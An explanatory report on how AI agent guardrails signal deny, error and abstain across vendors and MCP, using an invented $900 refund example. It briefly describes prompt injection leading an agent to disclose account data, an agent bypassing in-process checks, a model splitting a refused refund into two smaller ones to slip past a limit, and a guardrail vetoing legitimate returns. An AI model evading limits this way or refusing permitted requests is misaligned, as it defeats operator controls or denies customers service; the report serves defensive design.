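# What AI agent guardrails mean by deny, error and abstain, and whether vendors need a shared verdict contract

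## How an agent's action is checked and what a verdict is

A guardrail is a software check on what an AI system reads, writes or does. Some AI systems are agents, which act on other computer systems as well as producing text. A company that runs an agent often buys several checks from different vendors and applies them before the agent acts. Each check returns an answer about the proposed action, called a verdict. The check may refuse the action (deny), fail before it reaches an answer (error), or work properly without judging the action either way (abstain). Vendors use different words and status codes for these outcomes, or sometimes return nothing, and they also use the same word for different outcomes.

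One proposed remedy is a verdict contract, which is an agreed set of verdicts with defined meanings and defined duties for whoever receives them. When Microsoft announced its own specification for agent controls, it complained that companies scatter agent security across prompts, application code, classifiers and policy engines, and that no single contract describes how to evaluate and enforce a policy. Whether vendors need such a contract depends on what a verdict is, which in turn depends on how agents act.

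### Agents, tool calls and MCP

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out as a series of actions, with a language model choosing the actions, their order and their number as it goes. A customer service agent might fetch a support ticket, look up the customer's account, draft a reply, check the draft against a policy and send it. Given the same ticket again, it may choose different actions or a different order.

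Agents act through tools, which are functions or services such as a web search, a database query or a payment system. A tool call is a request to run a named tool with given arguments, for example a refund tool with an order number and an amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines tool calls broadly, as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, so looking up a balance and moving money both count.

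Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared set of rules for the messages between them. The Agentic AI Foundation describes three participants: the host is the application that the user works with, the server provides the tools, and a client inside the host maintains the connection to one server. A tool call is a short piece of structured text (JSON) containing the tool's name and its arguments. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits when they announced the July 2026 version. Under that version, the sender must also repeat the tool's name in the headers of the web request, so that a gateway can authorize the call without opening the message. The arguments remain in the message, so a gateway that reads only the headers can detect that an agent is trying to issue a refund,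 but not whether the refund is for $9 or $900.

Companies check an agent's tool calls because they cannot rely on the model to choose well. Text the agent reads may contain instructions planted to steer it, an attack known as prompt injection. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' scenarios, an agent follows such instructions in a support ticket and discloses account data. Writing "never refund more than $500" into the agent's own instructions makes a large refund less likely, but it doesn't stop the call if the model makes it anyway. The Model Context Protocol's draft specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it leaves the design of that step to each application.

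### Where a check sits

Security engineers divide checking between two components. A policy decision point (PDP) compares a description of an agent's tool call with the organisation's rules and returns a decision. A policy enforcement point (PEP) requests that decision and carries it out. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studied a system in which the enforcement point is a software library wrapped around each tool and the decision point is a separate web service. Software called a policy engine usually evaluates the rules.

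This division is older than agents. Network security guidance from the US standards agency NIST, SP 800-207, places the enforcement point between a user and a resource. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) moves the enforcement point to the tool call, so that a company can stop an agent from transferring funds even if the agent was allowed to read the account. The book also adds a third verdict, "review", to the usual two. It sends a lawful but consequential action to a person.

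An enforcement point can only pass on what reaches it, and that varies with its position. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, describes four positions in one working system:

- In the agent's own code, as a wrapper around each tool function. The wrapper has every argument and the tool's definition, but not the network address that the call will reach.
- In a hook, a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call. It has the tool name and input that the agent reports to it.
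- In a gateway in front of an MCP server. The gateway has the tool name and the arguments, and takes the caller's identity from its own configuration.
- On the network path, in a proxy that handles the agent's outgoing web traffic. The proxy has the destination and the top-level fields of the request, with no definition of the tool. Operators use it for agents whose code they do not control.

A refund limit is easy to apply in the wrapper, where the amount arrives as an argument. The proxy can apply it only if the amount is at the top level of the web request. However, the wrapper runs in the agent's own process, and Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can write code can in principle bypass a check there. Operators therefore often check at several positions, so a single tool call collects several verdicts.

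Microsoft's specification groups checks by when they run, at eight points from the agent's startup to its shutdown. The check on the user's message comes well before the check on a tool call's arguments. A content classifier may run at the earlier point and a policy engine at the later one, each with different information.

### Finding, decision, effect and record

An operator who finds the word "blocked" next to a refund on a dashboard could be looking at any of four things.

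A verdict could be a finding, meaning what a check observed before anyone decided what to do about it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that returns only findings. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of undesirable content and neither blocks nor passes anything. The developer chooses the threshold and how to respond.

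A verdict could be a decision, meaning the conclusion someone's rules draw from the findings (allow, deny, or send to a person), or an effect, meaning what happened to the action afterwards. The two can easily differ. A sample reply in AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* labels a request for financial advice `BLOCKED` and includes an apology to show in place of the original text. The label describes what the guardrail did with the text. If a developer sends the note on a refund through the same service and gets `BLOCKED` back, the refund stops only if the developer has written code to stop it. The HTTP status code doesn't show whether the guardrail intervened, since AWS documents a 200 ("success") for any completed check.

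Finally, a verdict could be a record that someone will read later. Shaw built a decision point that logs each decision before answering, then deliberately disrupted the system with crashes, frozen processes and full disks. In those runs, 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, reached the client only after it had stopped waiting. If an agent is set to refuse a call when no answer arrives in time, the log could then show "allow" for a call that never ran.

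POLAR, a guardrail from October 2026, shows the first three layers pulled apart on purpose. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, wanted to know before a tool call runs whether anyone could undo it. A human author writes down in advance what would reverse each tool: an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under some condition, a partial remedy such as a cancellation with a fee, or nothing. POLAR then looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed call and scores each step between 0 and 1. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step,

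φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in the sequence π,

so one irreversible step brings the total to zero.

Kang and colleagues call this result a "safety verdict", though in the terms above it is a finding. A separate component, the `DecisionPolicy`, turns it into approve, veto or escalate. Kang and colleagues wrote three versions of this component. The first vetoes the call if the search finds no complete sequence or the score falls below 0.80. The second looks for the user's consent in recent messages and asks for it if it finds none. The third writes a log entry and never blocks. A score of zero can therefore lead to a refusal, a question to the user, or no interruption, depending on the version.

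On simulated retail tasks, the veto version blocked 150 of one model's calls to return delivered goods because those calls have effects outside the system. That is an odd reason to refuse a return the customer wants, even if it is accurate. The model's average task score in retail fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and Kang and colleagues think refusals of legitimate requests are a plausible cause. They could not compare the three policies because their archived results conflicted, so POLAR illustrates the separation but does not measure its benefit.

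### Observe mode and enforce mode

Operators usually want to see how a rule would affect real traffic before they let it block anything. In observe mode, the decision point evaluates the rules and records its decision, but the action goes ahead regardless. In enforce mode, the action goes ahead only if the decision permits it. Because the decision and the outcome can differ in observe mode, Shaw's system records them in separate fields. A call that breaks a rule in observe mode gets a `decision` of DENY and an `effective_decision` of ALLOW. If no usable decision arrives, a separate setting applies, either fail-closed, which stops the action, or fail-open, which lets it run.

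AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two different settings that can take the value `LOG_ONLY`. If an operator sets it on a single policy, the engine evaluates that policy but leaves the result out of its decision. If an operator sets it on the whole engine, the gateway doesn't act on any of the engine's decisions, including those based on policies marked `ACTIVE`. Someone who checks only the list of policies could therefore think an active rule against large refunds is blocking them when it isn't.

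The logs may not make this clear. *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, from the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, reports a trial of the mode in which the tester could not tell from the log entries which calls the policy would have allowed or denied. AWS does report the difference in traces and in a count of how often a log-only policy would have changed the decision, but an operator has to know to look there.

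### Format and meaning

Two components agree on format if each can parse the other's messages, and on meaning if both would do the same thing with a given message. Engineers can quickly test whether components agree on format, but passing that test doesn't prove that they agree on meaning, though it is easy to assume it does.

Anthropic's Claude Code and a rival coding agent, Command Code, both run hooks at an event named `PreToolUse` and read the answer from a field named `permissionDecision`, so each can read a "deny" written for the other. But they differ when a hook finishes normally and prints nothing. Anthropic's documentation treats this silence as no decision. It "doesn't approve" the call, which continues through the usual permission process and may still be stopped there. Command Code's *Hooks Reference* defines the same silence as "no opinion, allow".

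Wording can be inconsistent even within one company's documentation. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, says to return an empty object "to allow the operation without changes". In a later example, tools that aren't explicitly approved still go through normal permission checks, so the behaviour is probably the same as in Claude Code. A developer who read only the earlier sentence would wrongly think that returning an empty object bypasses those checks.

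### A $900 refund

This example is invented, but its parts come from real products. A customer writes to a shop about a damaged order, and the shop's support agent tries to issue a $900 refund. Three checks run before the refund tool does: a content guardrail from vendor A, a policy engine from vendor B and a hook from vendor C. Two engineers at different shops, Ruth and Owen, have each connected these products and receive the same three replies. Every reply is well formed and uses only values its vendor documents.

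| Check | Reply | Ruth's reading | Owen's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A, content guardrail | Status 200, `{"action": "INTERVENED", "findings": [{"type": "BANK_ACCOUNT", "score": 0.81}]}` | The guardrail objects to this call. | The guardrail found a bank account number, which a refund needs anyway. |
| Vendor B, policy engine | Status 200, `{"decision": "DENY", "determining_policies": []}` | The rules forbid this refund. | No rule covers refunds, so the engine has no opinion. |
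| Vendor C, hook | Exit code 0, no output | Nobody has approved the call yet. | The hook has no objection, so the call may run. |

Owen bases his reading of vendor B on the empty list in its reply, even though the reply also contains the word DENY. AWS's policy engine, for example, allows a request only if some policy permits it, and AWS's sample code for a refund agent includes a policy that permits refunds under $500. The engine would refuse a $900 refund without naming a rule, because no rule matched. An engine with no refund rule at all would refuse in the same way. Classmethod's test log contains such a refusal, with "no determining policies" as the reason. Ruth is thinking of a spending limit that worked, while Owen is thinking of a product that his shop set up for database queries and never configured for payments.

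Ruth's integration holds the refund. Owen's pays it. Neither program reports a fault, and the two shops' logs contain the same three replies.

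## Deny: what is refused and how the refusal is delivered

A deny is a completed evaluation that concludes the action must not run. This definition excludes several things that vendors call denials. One of the errors in AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*, the reference page for Amazon's guardrail service, begins "Your request was denied due to exceeding the account quotas". The guardrail never examined what the developer sent, so this report classes the response as an error. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a detector for prompt injection, completes its evaluation and returns `attackDetected: true`. But Microsoft only recommends "review and action" in response, so the reply is a finding rather than a decision to stop the action.

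The definition leaves two things open: how much a deny rules out, and how the agent learns of it. Products differ on both.

### How much a deny covers

The narrowest deny covers a single tool call, as in fissible's *Verdict*, a package that adds permission checks to agents built with the web framework Laravel. If Verdict refuses a refund, the model receives a short structured reply with the status `not_executed`, the decision `deny` and the message "This action was not authorized." The developer can reword the message, but the reply contains nothing about the policy behind the refusal. The model may try again, and every attempt goes through all the checks again.

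A content guardrail denies a piece of text. When Amazon Bedrock Guardrails blocks a customer's complaint about a damaged order, the customer can rephrase it and have it checked again. If the application checks messages before passing them to the model, the model never receives the blocked one and needs no reason for the denial. The developer gets a reason, such as the name of the forbidden topic.

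A deny can also cover a whole tool. Under *Tools* (2026), the tool-call section of the Model Context Protocol specification, an MCP server may list only the tools that the caller's permissions allow. A refund tool, for example, could be missing from the list the model receives. If the model tries to call it anyway, the server may well answer "Unknown tool", as it would for a misspelled name. Retrying is pointless until someone changes the permissions, but the response doesn't indicate that.

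The broadest kind of deny ends the agent's entire run. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does this with a "tripwire". According to OpenAI's 2025 documentation, a guardrail function that finds a serious problem in the user's message triggers the tripwire, and the SDK stops the run by raising an exception. The model gets no explanation and no second attempt. By default, the guardrail runs at the same time as the agent, so the agent may already have called a tool when the run stops. A developer has to change a setting to make the guardrail finish before the agent starts.

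An agent that receives a bare "deny" for a $900 refund could correct the order number and resend the call, ask for $400 instead, look for another tool, or give up. Any of these might be right, depending on what the deny covered. The replies from Bedrock, Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor have no field indicating whether the agent should try again.

### How the refusal reaches the agent

Many products put the refusal inside an ordinary successful reply. According to fissible's documentation, "A denial is a result, not an exception." AuthZEN, a standard for querying decision points, doesn't treat a deny as an HTTP error either. This makes sense because the check did its job, and an error code would suggest that it hadn't. However, the receiver has to know which field of the reply to read, and code that tests only for status 200 will go ahead with the refused action, such as a refund.

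A program can also misread a refusal by checking the wrong field. fissible's package uses `not_executed` for a deny, for a call that needs a person's confirmation and for a call that exceeds a rate limit, so a program that reads only the status can't tell a final refusal from a request to wait. In Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, the sample reply has "Blocked due to policy violation." in the field that normally holds the model's answer. Only a separate field, `guardrail_info`, shows that a guardrail intervened, so a program that doesn't read it will treat the refusal as something the model wrote.

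Developers can also replace a tool's answer. Amazon's gateway for agents lets them install an interceptor, a small program that runs before the gateway contacts the tool. According to AWS's *Types of interceptors*, the interceptor can supply its own response, which the gateway returns immediately. The sample response has status 200 and an ordinary result. If a developer puts a refusal in such a response without marking it as one, the agent receives it as output from the tool, even though the tool never ran.

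If the refusal arrives as an HTTP error instead, a receiver that doesn't know the convention will at least stop, but it may misunderstand why. LiteLLM, a proxy that sits between applications and language models, returns status 400 when Model Armor finds something in an attached document. A 400 usually means the request was malformed, so a programmer could waste time looking for a formatting mistake. AWS also returns 400 when an account exceeds its quota, and advises resubmitting later. Code that follows this advice after LiteLLM's refusal will resend the document and be refused again. A 403 from AWS's guardrail service means the caller lacks permission to use the guardrail. A receiver could mistake this for a refusal, although the guardrail hasn't checked the refund.

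Some gateways add their own error codes. When Bedrock intervenes, WSO2 returns the code 900514 with Bedrock's reply inside. A program written for Bedrock itself does not recognize that code.

Exceptions interrupt a program, which suits a deny that covers the whole run. If the program doesn't catch the exception, it usually crashes and the refund doesn't go out. However, programmers often wrap calls to outside services in code that catches every exception and retries, and this code treats a refusal like a dropped connection.

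Command-line agents add one more channel, the number a program returns when it finishes. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a hook that exits with code 2 blocks the tool call, and the model receives the text the hook wrote to its error stream. Most other non-zero codes count as a fault in the hook, and the call continues. Programs conventionally report failure with code 1, so a developer who follows that convention to refuse the refund will let it through.

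### Protocol errors and tool errors in MCP

MCP has two ways to report a failure, and neither is designated for refusals. A protocol error returns a numeric code and a message instead of a result. It is for problems with the request itself, such as an unknown tool or a malformed message. A tool error is formally a successful result with `isError` set to true. It covers failed connections to other services, invalid input and "business logic errors". The specification's example is a flight search with a departure date in the past.

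Under the specification, clients should pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself, and they may also pass on protocol errors. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to the official TypeScript software kit, is stricter and states that protocol errors never reach the model. It advises developers to return a tool error if the model can recover from the failure, and to state the fix in the message.

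Suppose a server refuses the $900 refund. If it sends a protocol error, the refusal goes to the host application, which may never pass on to the model that a rule was involved. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines codes for mismatched headers, missing client capabilities and unsupported versions, as well as the standard codes for malformed messages, but none for a policy denial. The server would have to define its own code, which the protocol allows outside the reserved ranges, but this helps only clients that already recognize the code.

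If the server sends a tool error instead, the model receives the refusal through a channel meant for mistakes it can fix. Adobe's *Tool-level errors*, a troubleshooting page for its own MCP server, lists insufficient permissions next to "resource not found" as business logic errors. A person would react differently to these two messages, but a model can distinguish them only by their wording.

Patodiya (2026) notes in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* that the MCP schema treats a missing `isError` flag as success. A server that refuses a refund but omits the flag has therefore reported a successful refund, even if the accompanying text explains the refusal. Patodiya also found that some agent frameworks alter declared errors after they arrive.

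Developers can't always choose the channel either. The TypeScript kit catches exceptions thrown inside a tool, even those meant as protocol errors, and turns them into tool errors, with the exception's message as the text for the model. The only exemption is for cases where the user must open a web page. A programmer might therefore throw an exception to stop the agent, but the agent would receive a message prompting it to try something else.

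### What the July 2026 version changed

Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) were unclear about how to classify invalid input. According to an MCP proposal, the June 2025 version classed "invalid arguments" as a protocol error and "invalid input data" as a tool error, and implementations differed as a result. The current version classes input validation failures as tool errors.

The version of 28 July 2026 also added a `resultType` field to every result (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The core protocol defines two values: `complete` means the server has finished with the request, and `input_required` means it needs more information first. Clients must reject any value they don't recognise, but they must assume `complete` if an older server leaves the field out.

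This doesn't separate refusals from successes. The failed flight search in the specification has the type `complete`, as a paid refund would, and only `isError` distinguishes them. Extensions to the protocol may add values, so one could define a value for denials. A client without that extension would have to treat the reply as invalid, which is safer than treating it as a payment.

`input_required` gives servers a way to hold an action without refusing it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the steps:

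1. The client sends the refund request, and the server replies with `input_required`, usually with a question for the user and a block of text called `requestState`.
2. That reply ends the original request. The server doesn't have to remember anything about it.
3. The client gets an answer and sends the refund request again under a new number, along with the answer and the unchanged `requestState`.
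4. The server completes the refund, asks again or returns an error.

Because `requestState` passes through the client, the server must assume an attacker could have altered it. If it affects authorization, the server must be able to detect tampering. The specification also recommends tying it to the user, an expiry time and the details of the original request. Otherwise a client could attach the state from a $90 refund to a $900 one.

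The server must not assume that the client will ever come back. If nobody answers the question, the refund stays unpaid although no component denied it. A client that treated `input_required` as a deny would abandon refunds that needed only an answer. The opposite risk, which is less visible to the people involved, is that a handler always agrees and the question never stops a refund. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* explains that once a developer has registered a handler, the Ruby software kit answers such requests and resends the call automatically.

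### What the main content guardrails return

Most content guardrails predate this use. Their vendors built them to screen what people type and what models write back, and the results they return reflect that purpose. The table shows what five vendors' products return when they find a problem. The rows for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, and OpenAI's Agents SDK describe their 2025 releases.

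| Product | Reply when it intervenes | One value for both blocking and masking? | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, `ApplyGuardrail` | `action: GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` | **Yes** | The caller, using replacement text from the service |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, `InvokeGuardrailChecks` | A score for each check | No, it does neither | **The caller** |
| Azure AI Content Safety, Prompt Shields | `attackDetected: true` | No, it does neither | **The caller** |
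| Google Model Armor, called directly | `filterMatchState: MATCH_FOUND` | **Yes** | **The caller** |
| Google Model Armor, built into Vertex AI | `blockReason` or `finishReason` set to `MODEL_ARMOR` | No, these values mark blocks | Google's service |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | A refusal in place of the model's answer, or optionally a message marked as an exception | No, masking changes the text and the conversation continues | The toolkit |
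| OpenAI Agents SDK | An exception when a tripwire fires | No, the tripwire only stops the run | The toolkit |

Bedrock's `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` is the clearest case of one value with two meanings. If the guardrail removes a customer's name from a message, AWS returns the message with `{NAME}` in its place. If the guardrail blocks the message, AWS returns a canned reply. The top-level value is the same in both cases, but further down in the response each rule has its own result, either `BLOCKED` or `ANONYMIZED`. In one AWS sample, the rule against discussing cars blocks the message while the privacy rule masks the name "Zaid", so a receiver would have to treat a single block as overriding any number of masks.

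AWS defines the `actionReason` field only as a string. *Amazon Bedrock GUARDRAIL 拦截教程*, by the developer cloudsmithy, gives its values as "Guardrail blocked." and "Guardrail masked." A program could use these values to tell blocking from masking, though AWS has not promised to keep the wording. The main label also varies, since another part of Bedrock, described in AWS's *GuardrailEvent*, uses `INTERVENED`. Code that looks for only one spelling will miss the other.

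Adapters often discard the detail of how a guardrail intervened. Mozilla.ai publishes a library that gives many guardrails a common interface. According to its page *Bedrock Guardrails*, the library sets `valid` to true if Amazon Bedrock did nothing and to false if it intervened in any way, including by masking text. The library keeps the masked text in an extra field, but a shop that tests only `valid` would reject a refund because the guardrail had masked a name in the accompanying note.

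Google's `MATCH_FOUND` value leads to the same confusion between products. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* defines it as meaning that the input "did not pass one or more filters", which sounds like grounds for refusal. But the filter for sensitive data also reports `MATCH_FOUND` when it has removed that data. TrueFoundry and Bifrost both sell gateways that call Model Armor. According to TrueFoundry's documentation, its gateway blocks content whenever the overall value is `MATCH_FOUND`. Bifrost's gateway applies the cleaned text and lets the request continue. Google's documentation contains support for both choices. Going by these descriptions, if Model Armor removed a bank account number from a message, TrueFoundry's gateway would block the message and Bifrost's would let it through.

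Since version 3.14, Kong's gateway software has blocked a request when it doesn't recognise the type of filter result, according to Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*. Earlier versions silently ignored such results. A customer who switches on a new Google filter may now find that legitimate traffic stops.

When a product returns only a detection, another party decides whether to deny the request. API7, another gateway vendor, lets operators set the severity at which a finding from Azure's text moderation blocks a request (4 in its example). Two operators with different thresholds can get the same analysis from Azure and reach opposite decisions, so a log that attributes the deny to Azure is wrong.

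### A denial in observe mode

If a deny means the action must not run, can a check issue one in observe mode, where the action runs regardless?

The definition can accommodate this because it describes the evaluation's conclusion and leaves the effect to whatever enforces that conclusion. Shaw's system fits the definition, since it logs the deny separately from its effect. Bedrock, by contrast, can keep a finding without having a deny to record. In the sample reply in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter for violent content has `detected` set to true but `action` set to `NONE`, because the operator told the filter to take no action.

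An operator running a trial to learn how many refunds a rule would stop can count the denials in Shaw's logs. Bedrock's logs would show no blocked messages, so the operator would have to count detections and work out which of them the guardrail would have blocked or masked. The sum of the two counts would have no clear meaning.

A deny issued in observe mode also has to include the mode. If an adapter forwards only the word DENY, the next component will block the action, and customers will be refused during a trial that was supposed to affect nobody.

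### A refusal that looks like a failure

Suppose the shop's refund tool refuses the $900 request with a tool error: "Refund failed: amount must be under $500." The specification gives "value out of range" as an example of an error that a model can correct. A model that follows that guidance could issue two refunds of $450. Both would pass because each is under the limit, and the customer would get the full $900.

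By the definition, the first verdict was still a deny. The evaluation finished with the conclusion that the call must not run, and the call didn't run. The two smaller refunds were new calls with their own verdicts. The problem was the shop's rule, which limited how much the agent could request in one call, although the shop wanted to limit how much a customer could receive for one order.

A vaguer message would make this workaround harder to find. fissible's package does this by keeping the policy from the model. But if the agent had mistyped the amount, "This action was not authorized" would give it no way to correct the mistake, and the customer would wait longer for a legitimate refund. The MCP guide's advice to name the fix is good for mistakes but bad for refusals, and a server that sends both through `isError` has to choose a message style for each case without a field to mark the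 difference.

The wording of a refusal is not enough on its own. fissible promises that a model cannot overturn a denial by repeating the request, which is reasonable for identical requests because every retry gets the same checks. The company also concedes that its checks limit an agent's actions without judging what it is trying to do. Its package therefore offers limits on refunds per customer and a rule that the same action may run only once. A cap on the total refunded for the order would catch the second $450 refund, however the model interpreted the first refusal.

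A clearer deny would still help the agent's developer. Suppose the reply indicated that a rule blocked the refund, that the refusal covered the whole order, and that a smaller amount would also be refused. The host application could then stop the agent from trying again, or tell the customer how to appeal if the shop allows it. With only `isError` and a sentence of text, the application can't reliably tell a refusal under the shop's spending limit from an error caused by a mistyped date.

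## Error: when a check cannot reach a decision

An error is an evaluation that was due but didn't give the receiver a usable decision. The check may have crashed, replied too late, or replied in a form that the receiver's code couldn't parse. Unlike a deny, which is a conclusion about the refund, an error is a fact about the check. Either can leave the refund unpaid, but a denied request has to be changed or dropped, while after an error somebody has to get the check working and resubmit the same request. XACML, an older standard language for access rules, has a separate result for this case, called Indeterminate.

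### Five causes

| Cause | In the refund example | Would an identical retry help? | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service unreachable | The policy engine is down | Yes, once it is back | Whoever runs the engine |
| Timeout | The guardrail takes longer than the gateway waits | Often | Whoever runs the guardrail or sets the limit |
| Malformed request | The adapter sends the amount as text, not as a number | No | The adapter's programmer |
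| Fault inside a rule | A rule reads a field that the request doesn't contain | No | The rule's author |
| Unreadable reply | The check decided, but its JSON has a syntax error | Sometimes, if a language model wrote the reply | Whoever maintains the format or the parser |

Timeouts are awkward because a check may still reach a decision after the time limit, as happened thousands of times in Shaw's tests. Time limits also vary widely between products. The sample configuration in Envoy's *External Authorization*, a guide to the authorization filter of a widely used network proxy, allows a quarter of a second, while Claude Code allows most hooks ten minutes by default.

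When a receiver retries after a timeout, the check may already have reached a verdict that the receiver never saw, and if the check is a language model, the retry can return a different one. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model judging database migrations changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0, the setting that should make its output most repeatable.

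Some causes also last longer than others. An outage usually sets off an alarm and ends, but a malformed request or faulty rule produces the same error on every call of that kind. A system that fails open will let all of those calls through until someone notices the error in the logs.

### Hooks in Claude Code

By default, a tool call continues after most faults in a Claude Code hook. Anthropic's hooks reference describes a newer setting, `onFailure`, which operators can set to `"block"` to stop the call instead. In the table, "continues" means the call goes on to the usual permission process, which may still stop it.

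| What the hook does | Default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with code 2 | Call stops | Call stops |
| Exits with code 1 and prints plain text or nothing | Call continues | Call stops |
| Exits with code 1 but prints a valid JSON decision | The JSON decides | Call stops, even if the JSON allows it |
| Exits with code 0 but prints invalid JSON | Call continues | Call stops |
| Can't start because its program doesn't exist | Call continues | Call stops |
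| Reaches its time limit | Call continues | Call stops |
| Is a web service that returns status 500 or can't be reached | Call continues | Call stops |
| Exits with code 0 and prints a stray line of text, then a JSON deny | Call continues | **Call continues** |

The last row is the most troubling. Claude Code reads a hook's output as JSON only if the output contains nothing else. If the operator's shell prints a greeting at startup, the output no longer begins with a brace, so Claude Code treats all of it as plain text. Plain text from a command hook doesn't count as a failure, so `onFailure` never applies. The hook has refused the refund, but Claude Code behaves as if the hook had returned no decision.

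Some outcomes depend on details unrelated to policy, such as the language a check is written in. In Anthropic's example, a hook runs a script with Node, a program for running JavaScript. If the script is missing, Node exits with an ordinary failure code and the tool call goes ahead. Python exits with code 2 when it can't find a script, which blocks the call. By the documented rules, then, a misspelled file name disables a JavaScript check but makes a Python check block every tool call it covers. Anthropic makes an exception for missing files on a few other events, but not on tool calls.

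On Windows, the default also depends on whether the computer has Git Bash, a command-line program. Without it, a failed command hook can block the call even if nobody has set `onFailure`. Anthropic warns that a PowerShell hook of this kind stops blocking once the user installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds it, which changes the check from fail-closed to fail-open.

Claude Code can also use a tool on an MCP server as a hook. If that tool returns `isError: true`, Claude Code records a fault and lets the original call continue. A hook that uses `isError: true` to report a refusal therefore lets the refund through. Anthropic offers `onFailure` for command hooks and web-service hooks, but not for MCP tool hooks.

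### Network proxies

Proxies have dealt with the same choice for longer. Envoy can ask an outside service to authorize each request before forwarding it. Its `failure_mode_allow` setting determines whether Envoy allows the request if that service fails. The sample configuration sets it to false, so Envoy rejects the request (fail-closed).

Higress, a gateway built on Envoy, has a setting with the same name. According to Higress' *External Authentication*, it is off by default and applies when the connection fails or the authorization service returns a 5xx status (a server error). It doesn't cover a 400 ("bad request") or a 429 ("too many requests"). If the service rejects a malformed query or enforces a rate limit, the gateway probably treats the reply as a refusal, even though the service never evaluated the refund.

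### A Cedar rule that stops forbidding

A fault in a single rule is harder to notice than one that affects the whole check, because the policy engine still returns a normal decision. Cedar, the policy language behind AWS's policy engine for agents, has two kinds of rule, `permit` and `forbid`. It allows a request if at least one `permit` applies and no `forbid` does. If a rule produces an error during evaluation, Cedar skips it and decides using the others.

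Suppose the shop wants to close the loophole of two $450 refunds and writes a cap on the total for each order:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.refundedSoFar + context.amount > 500 };
```

If a customer has already received $450, the shop's order system sends `refundedSoFar` as 450, and a second refund of $450 would bring the total to $900. The `forbid` rule applies, and Cedar denies the request. But if an order has no earlier refunds, the order system leaves the field out instead of sending a zero. An agent now requests $900 on such an order:

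1. Cedar evaluates the `permit` rule, which applies to every refund.
2. Cedar evaluates the `forbid` rule, looks for `refundedSoFar`, and gets an error because the field is missing.
3. Cedar skips the `forbid` rule.
4. One `permit` applies and no `forbid` does, so the decision is Allow.

The cap works for repeat refunds and fails for every first refund. Cedar lists the error next to its decision, but an adapter that forwards only "Allow" discards the error.

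Skipping has the opposite effect on a `permit` rule. If the shop had written the limit as a condition on the permission ("permit if the total is at most $500"), the same missing field would have disabled the permission and stopped the refund. Whoever writes the rule therefore chooses between fail-open and fail-closed by how they word it, probably without realising it. Skipping also adds a third possible reading of vendor B's reply in the opening example, a DENY with no determining policies. A rule that would have permitted the refund may have hit an error and been skipped.

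There is a good reason to skip broken rules. If any error led to a deny, one careless rule could block every request that the engine evaluates, including those that the rule was never meant to cover. But this is little comfort to a shop that relies on a `forbid`. The author can protect the rule by testing for the field first:

```
when { !(context has refundedSoFar) ||
       context.refundedSoFar + context.amount > 500 };
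```

This version forbids the refund if the field is missing. Cedar also has a validator that checks rules against a description of the expected data. It would reject the original rule if the description marks the field as optional.

### When the check is a language model

A language model that acts as a guardrail writes its verdict as text, so it can reach a sound conclusion but express it in a form that no program can read. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote fifty scenarios, each with one fixed operation, such as a refund or a software deployment. Each scenario has four versions that differ only in the evidence of permission, and the operation is lawful in two and forbidden in two. For example, a refund might have an active delegation in one version and a revoked one in another. Three security specialists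 labelled every version.

The test set had 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. An enforcement point ran the operation if the model answered ALLOW and did nothing otherwise, so the set-up failed closed. Jing and colleagues recorded separately whether each decision was correct, whether it was usable, and what happened to the operation.

In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had to return its decision, reasons and supporting evidence in JSON. The researchers then repeated the test with the same prompt but added schema decoding, which restricts the model's output to a given JSON format.

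| Outcome | Forbidden requests, ordinary output | Lawful requests, ordinary output | Forbidden requests, schema decoding | Lawful requests, schema decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation ran | 0 | 10 | 0 | 71 |
| Model denied it | 22 | 3 | 80 | 9 |
| No usable decision | **58** | **67** | 0 | 0 |

The model stopped every forbidden operation both times. But with ordinary output, 58 of the 80 stops came from unusable replies, nearly all caused by JSON syntax errors. Unusable replies also blocked 67 legitimate requests. If the enforcement point had failed open, those 58 forbidden operations would have run.

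Jing and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment three times on each of two models. Without schema decoding, Qwen3.5-9B returned no usable decision for 117 to 124 of the 160 requests, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B returned none for 48 to 50. With schema decoding, every decision was usable in all six runs.

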